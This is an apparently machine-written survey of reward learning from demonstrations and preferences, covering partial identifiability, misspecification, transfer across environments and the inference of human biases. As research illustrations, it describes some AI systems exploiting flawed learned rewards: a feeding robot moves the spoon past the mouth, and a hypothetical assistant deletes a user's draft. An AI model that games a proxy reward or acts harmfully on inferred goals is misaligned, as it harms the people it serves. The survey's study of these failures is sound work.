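# Do learned reward functions generalise when the demonstrator's intent is only partly observed?

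## How robots learn goals from people, and what can go unobserved

Reward learning methods let a robot work out its goal from human behaviour, so nobody has to write the goal as a formula. A person might guide a robot arm through a task a few times, or watch two of its movements and pick the better one. The robot uses this evidence to fit a reward function, a rule that gives a number to states, actions or whole behaviours, and then acts to maximise the total. This is difficult because a few examples usually fit many different goals.

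Suppose a person shows a robot arm how to carry a mug of coffee across a table, steering it in a wide curve around a laptop. The robot could learn "avoid laptops" when the person meant "keep liquids away from electronics". Amin, Dennler and Bobu (2026), in *GIFT*, use a similar case to explain why learned rewards fail in new settings. Both rules fit every demonstration, but they call for different behaviour when there is a phone on the table, or when the robot has to carry a dry sponge past the laptop. Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, add that a person who teaches a similar movement may want the arm to stay close to her, or may simply like curved paths. Intent here means what the person wants across situations, including those the teaching didn't cover.

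### States, features and weights

A state is a description of the world at one moment, such as the positions of the gripper, the laptop and the person. An action is what the robot does in a state, and a policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Following a policy produces a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions such as one complete arm movement.

Most of the robot work on this question describes trajectories by features, measurable aspects of behaviour that a person might care about. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, use four for the coffee task: horizontal distance to the laptop, horizontal distance to the person, height above the table, and how upright the cup is. A linear reward multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

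R(τ) = w · φ(τ)

Here τ is a trajectory, φ(τ) is the list of its feature values summed over the movement, and w is the list of weights. Learning the goal means finding w. A positive weight on distance to the laptop gives a higher reward to trajectories that stay farther from it, and a weight of zero means that distance doesn't affect the reward.

This form is convenient, but the choice of features limits what the robot can learn. With the four features above, no setting of the weights expresses "keep liquids away from electronics", because none of them measures whether the cup holds liquid or whether another object is electronic. Even with a short list of features, the robot can get the weights wrong in many ways. Hwang and colleagues simulate people who care about five features, each of which a person may want more of, want less of, or ignore. That gives 242 distinct preferences, and a single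 demonstration will often fit many of them.

### From behaviour to weights

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the inference of a reward function from observed behaviour. The version that most of the robot experiments use comes from Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They look for a probability distribution over trajectories whose average features match those of the demonstrations. Many distributions do, so they take the one with maximum entropy, which adds no preference beyond what the match requires. It has a simple form:

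P(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Z

The model gives each trajectory a probability of exp(R)/Z, where R is its reward and Z is the sum of exp(R) over all possible trajectories, so the probabilities add up to one. Trajectories with equal reward are equally likely, and one extra unit of reward makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as likely. A person who chooses this way is called Boltzmann-rational. She favours better options but does not always take the best one. To fit the reward's feature weights, the algorithm compares the average features of the demonstrations with the averages that the current weights predict. If the person kept a mug farther from a laptop than the model predicts, the algorithm raises the weight on that distance. It stops when the averages agree.

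Ziebart and colleagues tried this on GPS records from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, covering more than 100,000 miles. On held-out trips, the most likely route under their model shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72.4% for a model that predicted the fastest route. So the method can learn something about what drivers weigh besides time, at least when the test trips come from the same city and drivers.

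Preference comparisons, in which a person chooses between two shown behaviours, rest on the same exponential idea with only two options on the table. The standard formula is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(person prefers B to A) = exp(R(B)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

When the two trajectories have equal rewards, the person is equally likely to choose either. When the rewards differ by one unit, the person picks the better trajectory about 73% of the time, and when they differ by three units, about 95%. The learner searches for the reward that makes the recorded choices most probable. Comparisons are easier to give than demonstrations, but Hwang and colleagues point out that each comparison carries at most one bit of information, so learning a single reward often takes thousands of them.

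Engineers can also do without a reward and train a policy to copy the demonstrated actions directly, which is called imitation or behavioural cloning. *Motion Reasoning for Goal-Based Imitation Learning* (2019) gives a reason to go beyond copying movements. If the goal is to fetch a bowl, it does not matter which hand takes it, or whether it comes from the cabinet or the dishwasher. A robot that has learned only the movement may repeat its old curve after somebody moves the laptop to the other side of the table, whereas a robot with a reward can plan a new path. However, the planner searches for whatever scores highest, so if the reward is wrong, the robot may do things that no demonstrator did.

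### Why part of the intent stays hidden

The evidence may fail to show what the person wants for four separate reasons. It matters which one applies, because more demonstrations fix only some of them.

In some cases, no amount of data could determine the demonstrator's reward function. Ziebart and colleagues call recovering the exact weights ill-posed, because setting every weight to zero makes all behaviour equally good, and so makes any demonstration optimal. The Bradley-Terry formula depends only on the difference between two rewards, so adding the same constant to every trajectory's reward changes no prediction. This ambiguity is harmless because the best trajectory stays the best. Other forms of the problem, which researchers call partial identifiability, do harm once the robot's surroundings change. With the maximum-entropy method, a robot whose average features match the demonstrator's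 gets as much reward as she did, whatever her true weights on those features are. But the match holds for the setting in which she taught, and isn't guaranteed at a new table with new objects.

A person may also fail to attend to something she cares about. Keeping a cup upright, avoiding collisions and minding the distance to a laptop are hard to do all at once, and Merker and colleagues describe a demonstrator who manages the first two while her distance to the laptop drifts from one demonstration to the next. They model this with a separate attention level β for each feature:

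P(τ) ∝ exp(β₁w₁φ₁(τ) + β₂w₂φ₂(τ) + …)

The demonstrations provide information only about the products of β and w. If β for the laptop is close to zero, every value of w for the laptop makes the demonstrations equally probable. Someone who does not care about the laptop and someone who cares but was watching the cup produce the same demonstrations. Distance to the laptop is then an underspecified feature, one that the person may care about but whose weight the demonstrations do not reveal. More demonstrations from the same distracted person will not help much, but asking her about the laptop might.

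People may also act on facts that the robot cannot sense. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) includes this case in its analysis, with a true reward that depends partly on information missing from the learner's input. The same problem could easily arise in the handover task of Hwang and colleagues. The task's state consists of 19 numbers for the position and rotation of the gripper and the positions of the person, the laptop and the table, and none of them records whether the mug is full. If a person steers wide with a full mug and cuts straight across with an empty one, her demonstrations will look inconsistent in the robot's data. More demonstrations would improve the robot's estimate of her average path, but the robot still couldn't learn that her choice of path depends on whether the mug is full.

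The last reason is that the demonstrations cover too few situations. If a laptop was the only device on the table in every demonstration, the person had no chance to show what she wants done about phones. Merker and colleagues mention obstacles at the edge of the workspace, which the arm rarely needs to react to. More data fixes this if it comes from different scenes. But demonstrations are slow and expensive to collect, and somebody has to guess in advance which differences will matter.

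The robot's recordings are usually not enough to distinguish these cases. It could learn to avoid laptops in any of the last three, or because the person really does mind only laptops.

### Wrong from the start, or unreliable later

Amin and colleagues distinguish two failures that look alike in a robot's behaviour. In reward misspecification, the robot learns the wrong reward from the training data. "Avoid laptops" explains the demonstrations but is not what the person meant, and it clearly but wrongly implies that the robot need not keep away from a phone. In out-of-distribution misgeneralisation, the learned reward is right within the training situations but unreliable on new inputs. Their example is a robot that has learned to pack a paintbrush into a bag for an art class and then encounters modelling clay. The training data did not determine a value for clay, so the learned reward may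 give it an arbitrary value, even though clay serves the same purpose as the paintbrush.

Misspecification and misgeneralisation call for different remedies. A robot with a misspecified reward needs better evidence about the goal or better assumptions. If the reward misgeneralises, it may be enough to treat a new object as a familiar one. GIFT does this by asking a language model to match the two objects, which lets it reuse an old reward without retraining. In practice, the boundary between the two failures is unclear. A reward that gives the paintbrush a high value and the clay an arbitrary one has also failed to capture "pack art supplies", and someone who sees only that the clay was left unpacked could classify the case as both.

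### Scoring a learned reward

To test a learned reward, researchers need a true reward to compare it with. In simulation, they write the true reward themselves and use it to generate the "human" data. Three measures are common in these tests.

Pairwise accuracy, which the robot papers call win rate, is the share of trajectory pairs in which the learned and true rewards rank the same trajectory higher. Amin and colleagues count a tie as half a point, so guessing scores 50%. Normalised reward measures behaviour near the top of the ranking. Merker and colleagues take the 20 test trajectories with the highest learned reward, average their true reward, and scale the result by the range of true rewards in the test set. Regret is the true reward lost by following the chosen policy instead of the best one. For a physical robot, Hwang and colleagues use the learned reward to select one trajectory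 from the test set and subtract its true reward from that of the best trajectory in the set.

A learned reward can score high on the first measure and still lead to high regret. Suppose that 100 trajectories have true rewards spread evenly from 0 to 1, and that a learned reward orders 99 of them perfectly but ranks the worst one first. It gets 99 of the 4,950 pairs wrong, for an accuracy of 98%. A robot that picks the top-ranked trajectory gets the worst one, and its regret is as large as it can be. Averaging over the top 20 mostly hides the problem, because the normalised reward falls only from about 0.90 to 0.86.

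Tien and colleagues trained reward functions on 52,326 comparisons in each of three simulated tasks. They computed the labels from a known true reward, and the learner's input contained all the information it needed. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

| Task (Tien and colleagues) | Pairwise accuracy on test data | Success rate, learned reward | Success rate, true reward |
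| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The gap comes from the learned reward, not from poor optimisation. In the feeding task, the bad policy collected a learned reward of 277, while the good policy would have collected only 124, so training did find behaviour that the learned reward favoured. That reward favoured a lower signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth, whereas the true reward depended on the distance between them. The two measures agree while the spoon is in front of the face, as it was in most of the training trajectories. The signed difference keeps falling once the spoon passes the mouth, so the robot moved it towards the back of the head. The test pairs came from the same source as the training pairs and rarely included spoon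 positions past the mouth.

Theory developed for language models, which developers also train on rewards learned from comparisons, adds two more reasons for caution. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) note that accuracy depends only on the order of the outputs, not on how far apart their rewards are. They prove that even a perfectly accurate reward function can make learning arbitrarily slow if it gives nearly the same reward to the outputs that the policy is likely to produce. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) point out that accuracy counts every wrong ranking as equally harmful, although some hardly affect training and a few even speed it up. Their modified accuracy measures, which weight errors by the harm they do, usually predict the trained model's performance better than standard accuracy does, though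 the correlation can still be weak.

Offline scores can still be useful. In robot experiments, *RoboReward* (2026) found a strong positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy on held-out trajectories and the success of policies trained with it. That study measured accuracy as the average size of the error, which reflects how far off the rewards are as well as whether they are in the right order. A reward's usefulness also depends on how it is used. According to the survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026), a reward that correctly recognises final success may still serve a planner badly if, for instance, it gives no signal along the way.

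Regret can also miss flaws in a learned reward when researchers compute it over a fixed list of trajectories. A robot limited to that list cannot find the strange movement that an unrestricted search would find, so low regret on the list is weaker evidence for the learned reward than good performance on the true reward by a policy trained on the learned one.

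## What demonstrations and preferences leave undetermined even with unlimited data

If two reward functions lead a person to behave in the same way, no number of demonstrations will reveal which one is hers. Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that Ng and Russell's 2000 paper, which formally introduced IRL, already described which rewards fit an optimal demonstrator when the reward depends only on the state. The extreme example is the all-zero reward, which fits any behaviour.

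The zero reward is easy to rule out if the robot assumes that the person is Boltzmann-rational, because someone with no preferences would then act at random. Potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999, is harder to get rid of. Choose any function Φ that gives each state a number, its potential. Then change the reward for taking action a in state s and arriving in state s' as follows:

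R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. The robot multiplies each reward by γ once for every step it must wait, so later rewards count for less.

Suppose the potential is 10 while the robot holds a mug and 0 otherwise, and γ is 0.9. Picking up the mug adds 9 to the reward, each step of holding it subtracts 1, and putting it down subtracts 10. If the robot picks up the mug, holds it for one step and puts it down, the discounted changes are 9, −0.9 and −8.1, which add up to zero. On every trajectory, the later potentials cancel in the same way, so the total changes only by −Φ of the starting state, which the robot's actions cannot affect. R' looks like the reward of someone who wants mugs picked up, but it leads to the same behaviour as R.

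This ambiguity is harmless even when the robot's surroundings change, because the potentials cancel whatever the robot does and wherever it ends up. But the cancellation depends on the discount factor γ. A robot that used the same R' with a discount factor of 0.5 would count the extras as 9, −0.5 and −2.5, and would gain 6 by picking up a mug for no reason.

### When ambiguity is harmless

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) gives a general test for whether an ambiguity matters. It treats a data source as a function f from a reward to the unlimited data that a person with that reward would produce. Two rewards belong to the same group if f returns the same data for both. A learner that fits the data perfectly may learn any reward in the true reward's group.

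A second function g describes what the reward is for. It might return the best policy in a particular kitchen, for example. The ambiguity is harmless if, for every pair of rewards,

f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

The same demonstrations may be enough for one purpose but not for another. If all the reward functions that fit the demonstrations lead to the same policy in the training kitchen, the robot can use any of them there, but they may lead to different policies in another kitchen.

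The theorems that follow assume a finite number of states and actions, unlimited data, and a learner that correctly models how the person's reward produces her behaviour. Real projects don't fully meet any of these assumptions, so the theorems give an upper limit on what a learner can find out.

### What demonstrations leave open

Optimal demonstrations leave the most about the reward undetermined. If a person always acts optimally, and uses every optimal action some of the time, the learner finds out which actions are best in the states she visits, but not how much better they are. Skalse and colleagues prove that any reward with the same optimal actions fits this behaviour equally well. In states she never visits, the reward can be almost anything that doesn't make going there more attractive than what she did.

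A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator reveals more, because she makes costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. From the frequency of her mistakes the learner can work out how much worse each action is. Two ambiguities remain in this case. One is potential shaping. The other, which Skalse and colleagues call S'-redistribution, changes the rewards of an action's possible outcomes while keeping their average the same:

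E[R₁(s, a, S')] = E[R₂(s, a, S')]

S' is the next state, and E is the average over the next states that the action can lead to. This ambiguity exists because a person chooses her action before she knows the outcome, so her choice depends only on the average. Skalse and colleagues get the same result for the maximum causal entropy model, in which the person maximises her reward plus a bonus for varied behaviour. If the learner sees trajectories rather than the complete policy, the rewards of transitions that the person can never reach are also undetermined.

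### A gripper that works half the time

Suppose a robot chooses once between waiting and pushing an object towards a shelf, and the task then ends. With its current gripper, a push is equally likely to land the object on the shelf or the floor. Reward A gives +1 for the shelf and −1 for the floor, and reward B gives the reverse. Both give 0.2 for waiting.

A push is worth zero on average under both reward A and reward B, so an optimal demonstrator waits. In both cases, a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator waits 55% of the time and pushes 45%. A learner that infers B when the demonstrator meant A therefore loses no reward, as long as the gripper stays the same.

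| Chance that a push reaches the shelf | Average reward for pushing under A | Average reward for pushing under B | Best action under A | Best action under B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | Wait | Wait |
| 90% | 0.8 | −0.8 | Push | Wait |
| 10% | −0.8 | 0.8 | Wait | Push |

The robot that learned B can choose badly when the gripper is changed. With a gripper that succeeds 90% of the time, it waits and earns 0.2 under A, when pushing would have earned 0.8. With one that succeeds 10% of the time, it pushes and earns −0.8 under A, when waiting would have earned 0.2. More demonstrations with the original gripper would not have prevented these mistakes. A few with the 90% gripper might have, because an optimal demonstrator would push if her reward were A and wait if it were B. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator would push 65% of the time under A and 27% under B.

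Skalse and colleagues prove a much more general version of this. Some actions may have different outcome probabilities in a new environment than in the training environment. Whatever the true reward is, and whatever average rewards we choose for those actions in the new environment, some reward function produces those averages and still fits the training demonstrations perfectly. So demonstrations from one environment cannot guarantee good behaviour in another if the learner places no restriction on how rewards depend on outcomes.

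The size of the change matters. In the gripper example, a reward of +x for the shelf and −x for the floor fits the original demonstrations for every x, including negative values. With a gripper that succeeds 51% of the time, a push is worth 0.02x on average, so the learner would have to pick x = 50 for the push to appear worth 1. If it only considers x between −1 and 1, the push is never worth more than 0.02, and the robot correctly waits. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee for unrestricted rewards, but it doesn't imply that a sensible algorithm will often fail badly after a small change.

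### What comparisons leave open

Comparisons can separate A from B without a second gripper, because a person who watches two recordings sees where the object landed and can judge the outcomes. If she compares a push that reached the shelf with one that ended on the floor, she prefers the shelf 88% of the time under A and 12% under B.

Skalse and colleagues consider a person who compares possible trajectory fragments of any length, down to single steps, and whose errors follow the Bradley-Terry model. Unlimited comparisons of this kind determine the reward of every transition that can occur. If she compares only complete trajectories from the starting states, some potential shaping remains undetermined, as do the rewards of transitions that no trajectory reaches.

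The learner needs the demonstrator to make errors in order to tell some reward functions apart. Suppose that rewards A and C both give +1 for the shelf and 0.2 for waiting, but the floor gets −1 under A and −10 under C. Someone who never errs ranks the shelf first, waiting second and the floor last under both. But if the robot's gripper reaches the shelf on 90% of pushes and the floor on the rest, a push is worth 0.8 under A and −0.1 under C, so the robot should push under A and wait under C. The demonstrator's errors reveal the difference, because a Boltzmann-rational person choosing between waiting and the floor picks waiting 77% of the time under A and practically always under C.

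| Unlimited data of this kind | What stays open, according to Skalse and colleagues |
| --- | --- |
| An optimal policy that uses every optimal action | Any change that keeps the same optimal actions |
| A Boltzmann-rational policy | Potential shaping and S'-redistribution |
| Boltzmann-rational trajectories | The same, and the rewards of unreachable transitions |
| Noisy comparisons of trajectory fragments | Only the rewards of impossible transitions |
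| Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories | Potential shaping with equal potential in all starting states, and the rewards of unreachable transitions |
| Error-free comparisons of complete trajectories | The same, the scale of the reward, and possibly more |

The good result for noisy comparisons assumes that the person judges every pair many times, so that the learner can estimate how often she picks each side, and that her errors follow the exponential formula exactly. Real people answer a question once or twice, and their errors may follow another pattern.

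Most of this ambiguity is harmless for a robot that stays in the training environment. Skalse and colleagues find that nearly all the data sources they study, including optimal demonstrations, contain enough information to compute an optimal policy there. The exception is error-free comparisons, which lack this information when outcomes depend on chance, as reward C illustrates.

### Watching the same goal in two environments

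A demonstration mixes two things that the learner would like to separate: the reward a person gets now and the value she expects later. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe this mixture exactly for a person who follows the maximum causal entropy model. Every reward that explains her policy has the form

r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s'|s, a) v(s')

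Here π(a|s) is the probability that she takes action a in state s, λ sets how random her choices are, and T(s'|s, a) is the probability that taking action a in state s leads to s'. The function v gives the total value she expects from each state onwards. The learner can choose any v, and exactly one reward fits each choice.

Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. A grid with 100 cells and four moves has 400 unknown rewards. The demonstrations supply 300 independent numbers, because the four probabilities in each cell must add up to one. That leaves 100 unknowns, one value of v for each cell.

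The terms with v resemble potential shaping but are more dangerous. In Ng, Harada and Russell's formula, the potential depends on the state the robot actually reaches, so the terms cancel in every environment. The reward r(s, a) contains an average over the outcomes in the training environment because it cannot depend on the next state, and that average is wrong once the outcome probabilities change. The gripper problem has this form if the shelf and the floor are states with their own rewards.

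A second environment helps because the same reward has to fit both. The learner writes down the formula twice, once for each environment, and sets the two versions equal. This produces a system of linear equations in the two value functions. Cao and colleagues prove that if the environments are different enough, the equations determine the reward up to an added constant. Two people with the same reward but different discount factors can serve the same purpose. The constant is harmless in a task that never ends, since the robot collects it whatever it does. (In a task that the robot can end early, a constant for every step could encourage it to dawdle or to stop.)

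Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn "different enough" into something that a computer can check. For each action a, write the transition probabilities in the two environments as matrices T¹ₐ and T²ₐ. Put I − γ₁T¹ₐ next to I − γ₂T²ₐ, where I is the identity matrix, and stack the results for all the actions. The learner can recover the reward up to a constant if and only if

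rank = 2|S| − 1

where |S| is the number of states. There are 2|S| unknown values, one for each state in each environment. The rank is the number of independent equations, and one unknown always stays free because of the constant.

The condition is often easy to meet. Rolland and colleagues generated 100 random problems with 18 states and five actions, and the rank was the required 35 every time. In a grid with 100 cells, changing only how often moves went astray, or only the discount factor, was enough to meet the condition.

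Using discount factors this way requires the learner to know them, which is hard when the demonstrators are people. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024) show that if the learner assumes the wrong discount factors, either no reward fits the demonstrators' behaviour, or exactly one does, up to a constant, and it may not be the true one. The second outcome is worse because the reward fits perfectly, so nothing in the fit reveals the error. In their experiments with more than two demonstrators, however, only a small set of discount factors allowed any reward to fit, so extra demonstrators may expose a wrong assumption.

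Observing a person as a deadline approaches can replace observing her in a second environment. As the deadline nears, she has less future to plan for, so she may act differently in the same state. Cao and colleagues prove that these changes in behaviour can determine the reward up to a constant from a single environment. Their proof requires that the reward stays the same over time, that the learner knows what the person receives at the end, and that her actions lead to sufficiently varied sequences of states.

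### What no number of environments reveals

Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of demonstrators can identify the reward if the state includes a variable that changes independently of the demonstrators' actions and the rest of the state. For example, suppose a timer switches a lamp in the workshop on and off, whatever the demonstrator does. Adding 5 to the reward whenever the lamp is on would not change her behaviour, however many workshops she teaches in.

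This often does no harm. In Rolland and colleagues' simulated grid with wind, the wind direction was such a variable, so the learned reward never matched the true one. After four demonstrators in different winds, adding more did not narrow the reward further, but the learned reward still produced the right policy under a new distribution of winds. They also prove that every reward that fits the first two environments leads to an optimal policy in a third if and only if a demonstrator in the third would add no further information about the reward.

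The lamp would fail this condition if the robot could reach the switch. The earlier demonstrations never showed whether the demonstrator cared about the lamp, as they would have if she could have turned it on or off. The robot might then switch it on and leave it on, even though she never had a reason to want that.

Restricting the reward to a few known features reduces the ambiguity. Rolland and colleagues tested this on a simulated firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity varies independently of its decisions. With 400 states, demonstrators in two environments gave a matrix of rank 552, but identifying the reward required rank 799. When they assumed the reward was a weighted sum of three known features, the same two environments determined it exactly. Most of the robot experiments with coffee mugs and laptops make a similar assumption. If the person cares about something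 outside the listed features, however, the learner may find a unique set of weights for the wrong reward.

### When the two environments are nearly alike

The rank condition assumes that the learner knows each demonstrator's policy perfectly. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example where a very small error in the policies ruins the result.

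There are two states and two actions, and the true reward is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0. In the first environment, the next state is 0 with probability 0.75 whatever the demonstrator does, so she picks between the actions at random. In the second environment, the next state is 0 with probability 0.25, but taking one of the actions in state 0 raises this probability by a small amount β, so she chooses that action very slightly less often than the other. The rank condition holds for every β above zero.

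Suppose the learner returns the exact opposite of the true reward. The first demonstrator's behaviour is optimal for this reward, because all behaviours in that environment are equally good. The second demonstrator's behaviour is very nearly optimal for it. If β is 0.01, she takes the slightly harmful action about 49.8% of the time, and someone with the opposite reward would take it about 50.2% of the time. The learner would have to see her make roughly 200,000 choices in that state to tell the two apart reliably.

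Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour then move the learned reward to a new environment where actions matter a great deal. The resulting policy loses about 4.81, measured by the true reward. For scale, an agent that stayed in the rewarded state forever would collect a discounted reward of 10.

They propose to measure how different the two environments are, instead of asking only whether they differ. In each environment, the reward changes that leave behaviour the same form a subspace, like a line or a plane in more dimensions. If the subspaces for two environments point in almost the same direction, a large error in the reward can be almost invisible in both. The principal angles between the subspaces measure this. The first angle is always zero, because an added constant is invisible everywhere, so the second one, θ, is what counts. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the loss in any new environment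 is at most

ε = ε̂ / (ησ sin²(θ/2))

where ε̂ is how far from optimal the demonstrators are under the learned reward, and η and σ are constants that depend on the problem. For small angles, halving θ makes the bound about four times as large. They also prove a weaker result for a single demonstrator. Her reward transfers approximately to environments close to her own, provided that the learner limits how far apart the rewards it considers can be. The 51% gripper with x between −1 and 1 is a case of this kind.

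These bounds are probably too pessimistic to use as they stand, because the constants are large and, under the usual entropy model, the bound grows exponentially with the planning horizon. Experiments did show an effect in the predicted direction, though only in a small simulated grid. One demonstrator faced a north wind and the other an east wind, and the learned reward transferred better to new conditions when the winds were stronger.

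For someone teaching a robot, a second environment is useful if it makes people with different goals act differently. A gripper that succeeds 51% of the time would be enough in theory, but a Boltzmann-rational person would push 45.5% of the time under reward A and 44.5% under reward B, so it would take many demonstrations to tell the two rewards apart. With a gripper that succeeds 90% of the time, a handful of demonstrations is enough.

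### Rewards that depend only on the state

The learner sometimes doesn't need a second environment if it assumes the reward depends only on the state, not the action. In 2018, Fu, Luo and Levine published conditions under which this works, and Cao and colleagues generalised them.

Assuming that the reward depends only on the state helps because it excludes most potential shaping. Shaping adds the average potential of the next state, which usually depends on the action, so the learner can discard the shaped reward. The shaped reward still depends only on the state if, in each state, the average potential of the next state is the same for every action. When only constant potentials have this property, the demonstrations determine the reward up to a constant, and the robot can use it under new dynamics. Rolland and colleagues point out that this is the same condition under which two discount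 factors in one environment identify a reward.

The condition fails with the 50% gripper. A potential of 2 for the shelf, −2 for the floor and 0 for the state after waiting averages zero over the next state whether the robot pushes or waits. Rewards A and B can both depend on the state alone and still fit the data. Identifying a state-only reward requires actions with sufficiently varied effects, which an environment with only one real decision cannot provide.

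The assumption that reward depends only on the state also has to be true. It looks reasonable in the coffee task, since the distance to the laptop and the angle of the cup are properties of the state. But if someone cares how hard the arm pushes, her reward depends on the action, unless the state records the force. A learner that makes the assumption anyway will have to fit her behaviour by assigning false values to places and objects.

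### Using demonstrations and comparisons together

Combining two kinds of data reduces the ambiguity if each rules out rewards that the other allows. In the gripper example, error-free comparisons and Boltzmann-rational demonstrations with the 50% gripper together rule out both B and C. The comparisons rule out B, because the person ranks the shelf above the floor, but they cannot rule out C. The demonstrations cannot rule out B, but they rule out C, because under C the person would push less than 1% of the time instead of 45%.

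Some ambiguity remains even then. A reward of +5 for the shelf and −5 for the floor still fits, but with a gripper that succeeds 55% of the time, it would lead the robot to push, whereas A would lead it to wait. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining such complementary sources always narrows the set of rewards. They add that most sources have similar kinds of ambiguity within one environment, so changing the environment may help more than asking another type of question.

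With limited data, there is a more practical reason to combine demonstrations and preferences. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, argue that a demonstration carries more information than a comparison but is less accurate, because robots are hard to steer. Their method, DemPref, first uses demonstrations to work out which feature weights are plausible. It then generates trajectories for the person to compare, chosen so that the person's answer should rule out as many of the remaining weights as possible.

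In three simulated tasks, the robot's estimate was as close to the true weights after one demonstration and 10 comparisons as it was after 20 to 35 comparisons alone. In the simulated arm task, the robot learned more slowly with three demonstrations than with one, which Palan and colleagues attribute to the poor quality of the demonstrations.

They also asked 15 people to teach a real robot arm to reach a goal, stay low and avoid a block. Each person tried IRL with five demonstrations and DemPref with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. When the researchers changed the layout for the test, in many cases the robot that had learned only from demonstrations didn't try to reach the goal. IRL had often given too much weight to avoiding the block, and in one of the test layouts the block stood closer to the robot, so the penalty for approaching it outweighed the reward for reaching the goal.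 Participants judged the DemPref robot significantly better at the task.

The wrong weights look like a result of partial identifiability, since the training layout may not have revealed how the person would trade off the goal against the block. But many participants struggled to steer the arm with a keyboard, and poor demonstrations could have produced the same weights. The study doesn't separate the two explanations. If poor demonstrations were the cause, better controls would have helped the demonstration-only robot as much as a new layout.

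*MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) combined demonstrations and comparisons with ratings and stop signals, in which a supervisor halts the robot once its behaviour gets bad enough. On a 10-by-10 grid, two demonstrations let the learner infer rewards confidently along the demonstrated path but left large areas undetermined. With 256 comparisons, the learner covered more of the grid, but it sometimes gave high rewards to squares that trajectories only passed through on the way to the goal. Ratings identified the goal but gave little information about the area around it.

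Baur and colleagues then kept the learned rewards fixed, changed the dynamics and trained new policies. In two grids with more random movement, and in a simulated pendulum with altered proportions, performance fell more slowly when the rewards were learned from all four types of feedback together than from any one type. But in a lunar landing task, demonstrations alone also held up well under stronger gravity and wind. On the grids, a single informative type often beat a mixture with the same total number of examples. The researchers simulated all the feedback, using the kinds of noise model that the learner assumes. When they made the demonstrations noisier than the learner assumed, the combined method kept only 38% to 50% of its performance, even though the other three types of feedback were intact.

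## When the demonstrator's attention and mistakes are unknown

The theorems in the previous section assume that the learner knows how a person's reward produces her behaviour. In practice nobody knows this, and Skalse and Abate point out that a complete account would settle many of the main questions in cognitive science and psychology. Learners instead use a simple model, usually that the person is Boltzmann-rational, and infer the reward that would have made the model behave as she did. If the model is wrong about how she plans, the error carries over into the inferred reward.

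*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline anyway. Most people would say she underestimated the work. A learner that assumes she overvalues the near future might conclude instead that she enjoys writing late at night. An assistant acting on this conclusion could delete her draft so that she can enjoy writing it again.

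### One behaviour, many explanations

An obvious remedy is to infer the person's way of planning from her behaviour too. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that behaviour alone cannot do this. They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, which is a function that turns any reward into a policy. The learner sees only the result, π = p(R), and many pairs give the same π. Take someone who always steers a mug around the laptop:

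| What she wants | How she plans |
| --- | --- |
| Mugs far from laptops | She chooses the best plan |
| Mugs close to laptops | She chooses the worst plan for her goal |
| Nothing | She steers around laptops whatever she wants |
| To make exactly the movements she makes | She does whatever pays most at each moment |

If the learner can assume any planner, every reward fits the demonstrator's behaviour. Observing her in a second environment, which resolved much of the ambiguity in the previous section, doesn't help here, because someone who wants the opposite outcome and always plans as badly as possible will behave in every environment like someone who wants the original outcome and plans well. Without some assumption about the planner, any policy the robot follows will have, under some reward, at least half of the worst possible regret.

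Armstrong and Mindermann test whether the first row of the table is the most natural explanation by measuring the simplicity of each explanation as the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A program for the second row is the program for the first with two minus signs added, so it is almost as short. The programs for the last two rows are even shorter, because they contain little beyond the information needed to reproduce the person's behaviour, which every explanation must include.

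A sensible explanation probably needs to be longer, because it has to specify where the demonstrator errs and by how much. Armstrong and Mindermann mention anchoring, in which an irrelevant number changes how much people will pay for something. A full account would have to explain why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part of the argument is a conjecture, and all the comparisons of length assume a reasonable programming language. But the problem with the minus signs is enough to show that preferring simpler explanations can't distinguish a goal from its opposite.

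The result doesn't rule out reward learning, but the learner needs assumptions about what people want or how well they plan, and it can't get all of them from watching people. People can judge each other's goals and mistakes, and often agree, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share such assumptions.

### Learning a person's biases

Shah and colleagues tried to find out how few assumptions a learner needs to infer a person's reward. They assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. That assumption alone can't distinguish someone who maximises a reward from someone who minimises its negative, so they also assumed either that the learner knows the person's reward in some of the tasks or that the person is close to optimal.

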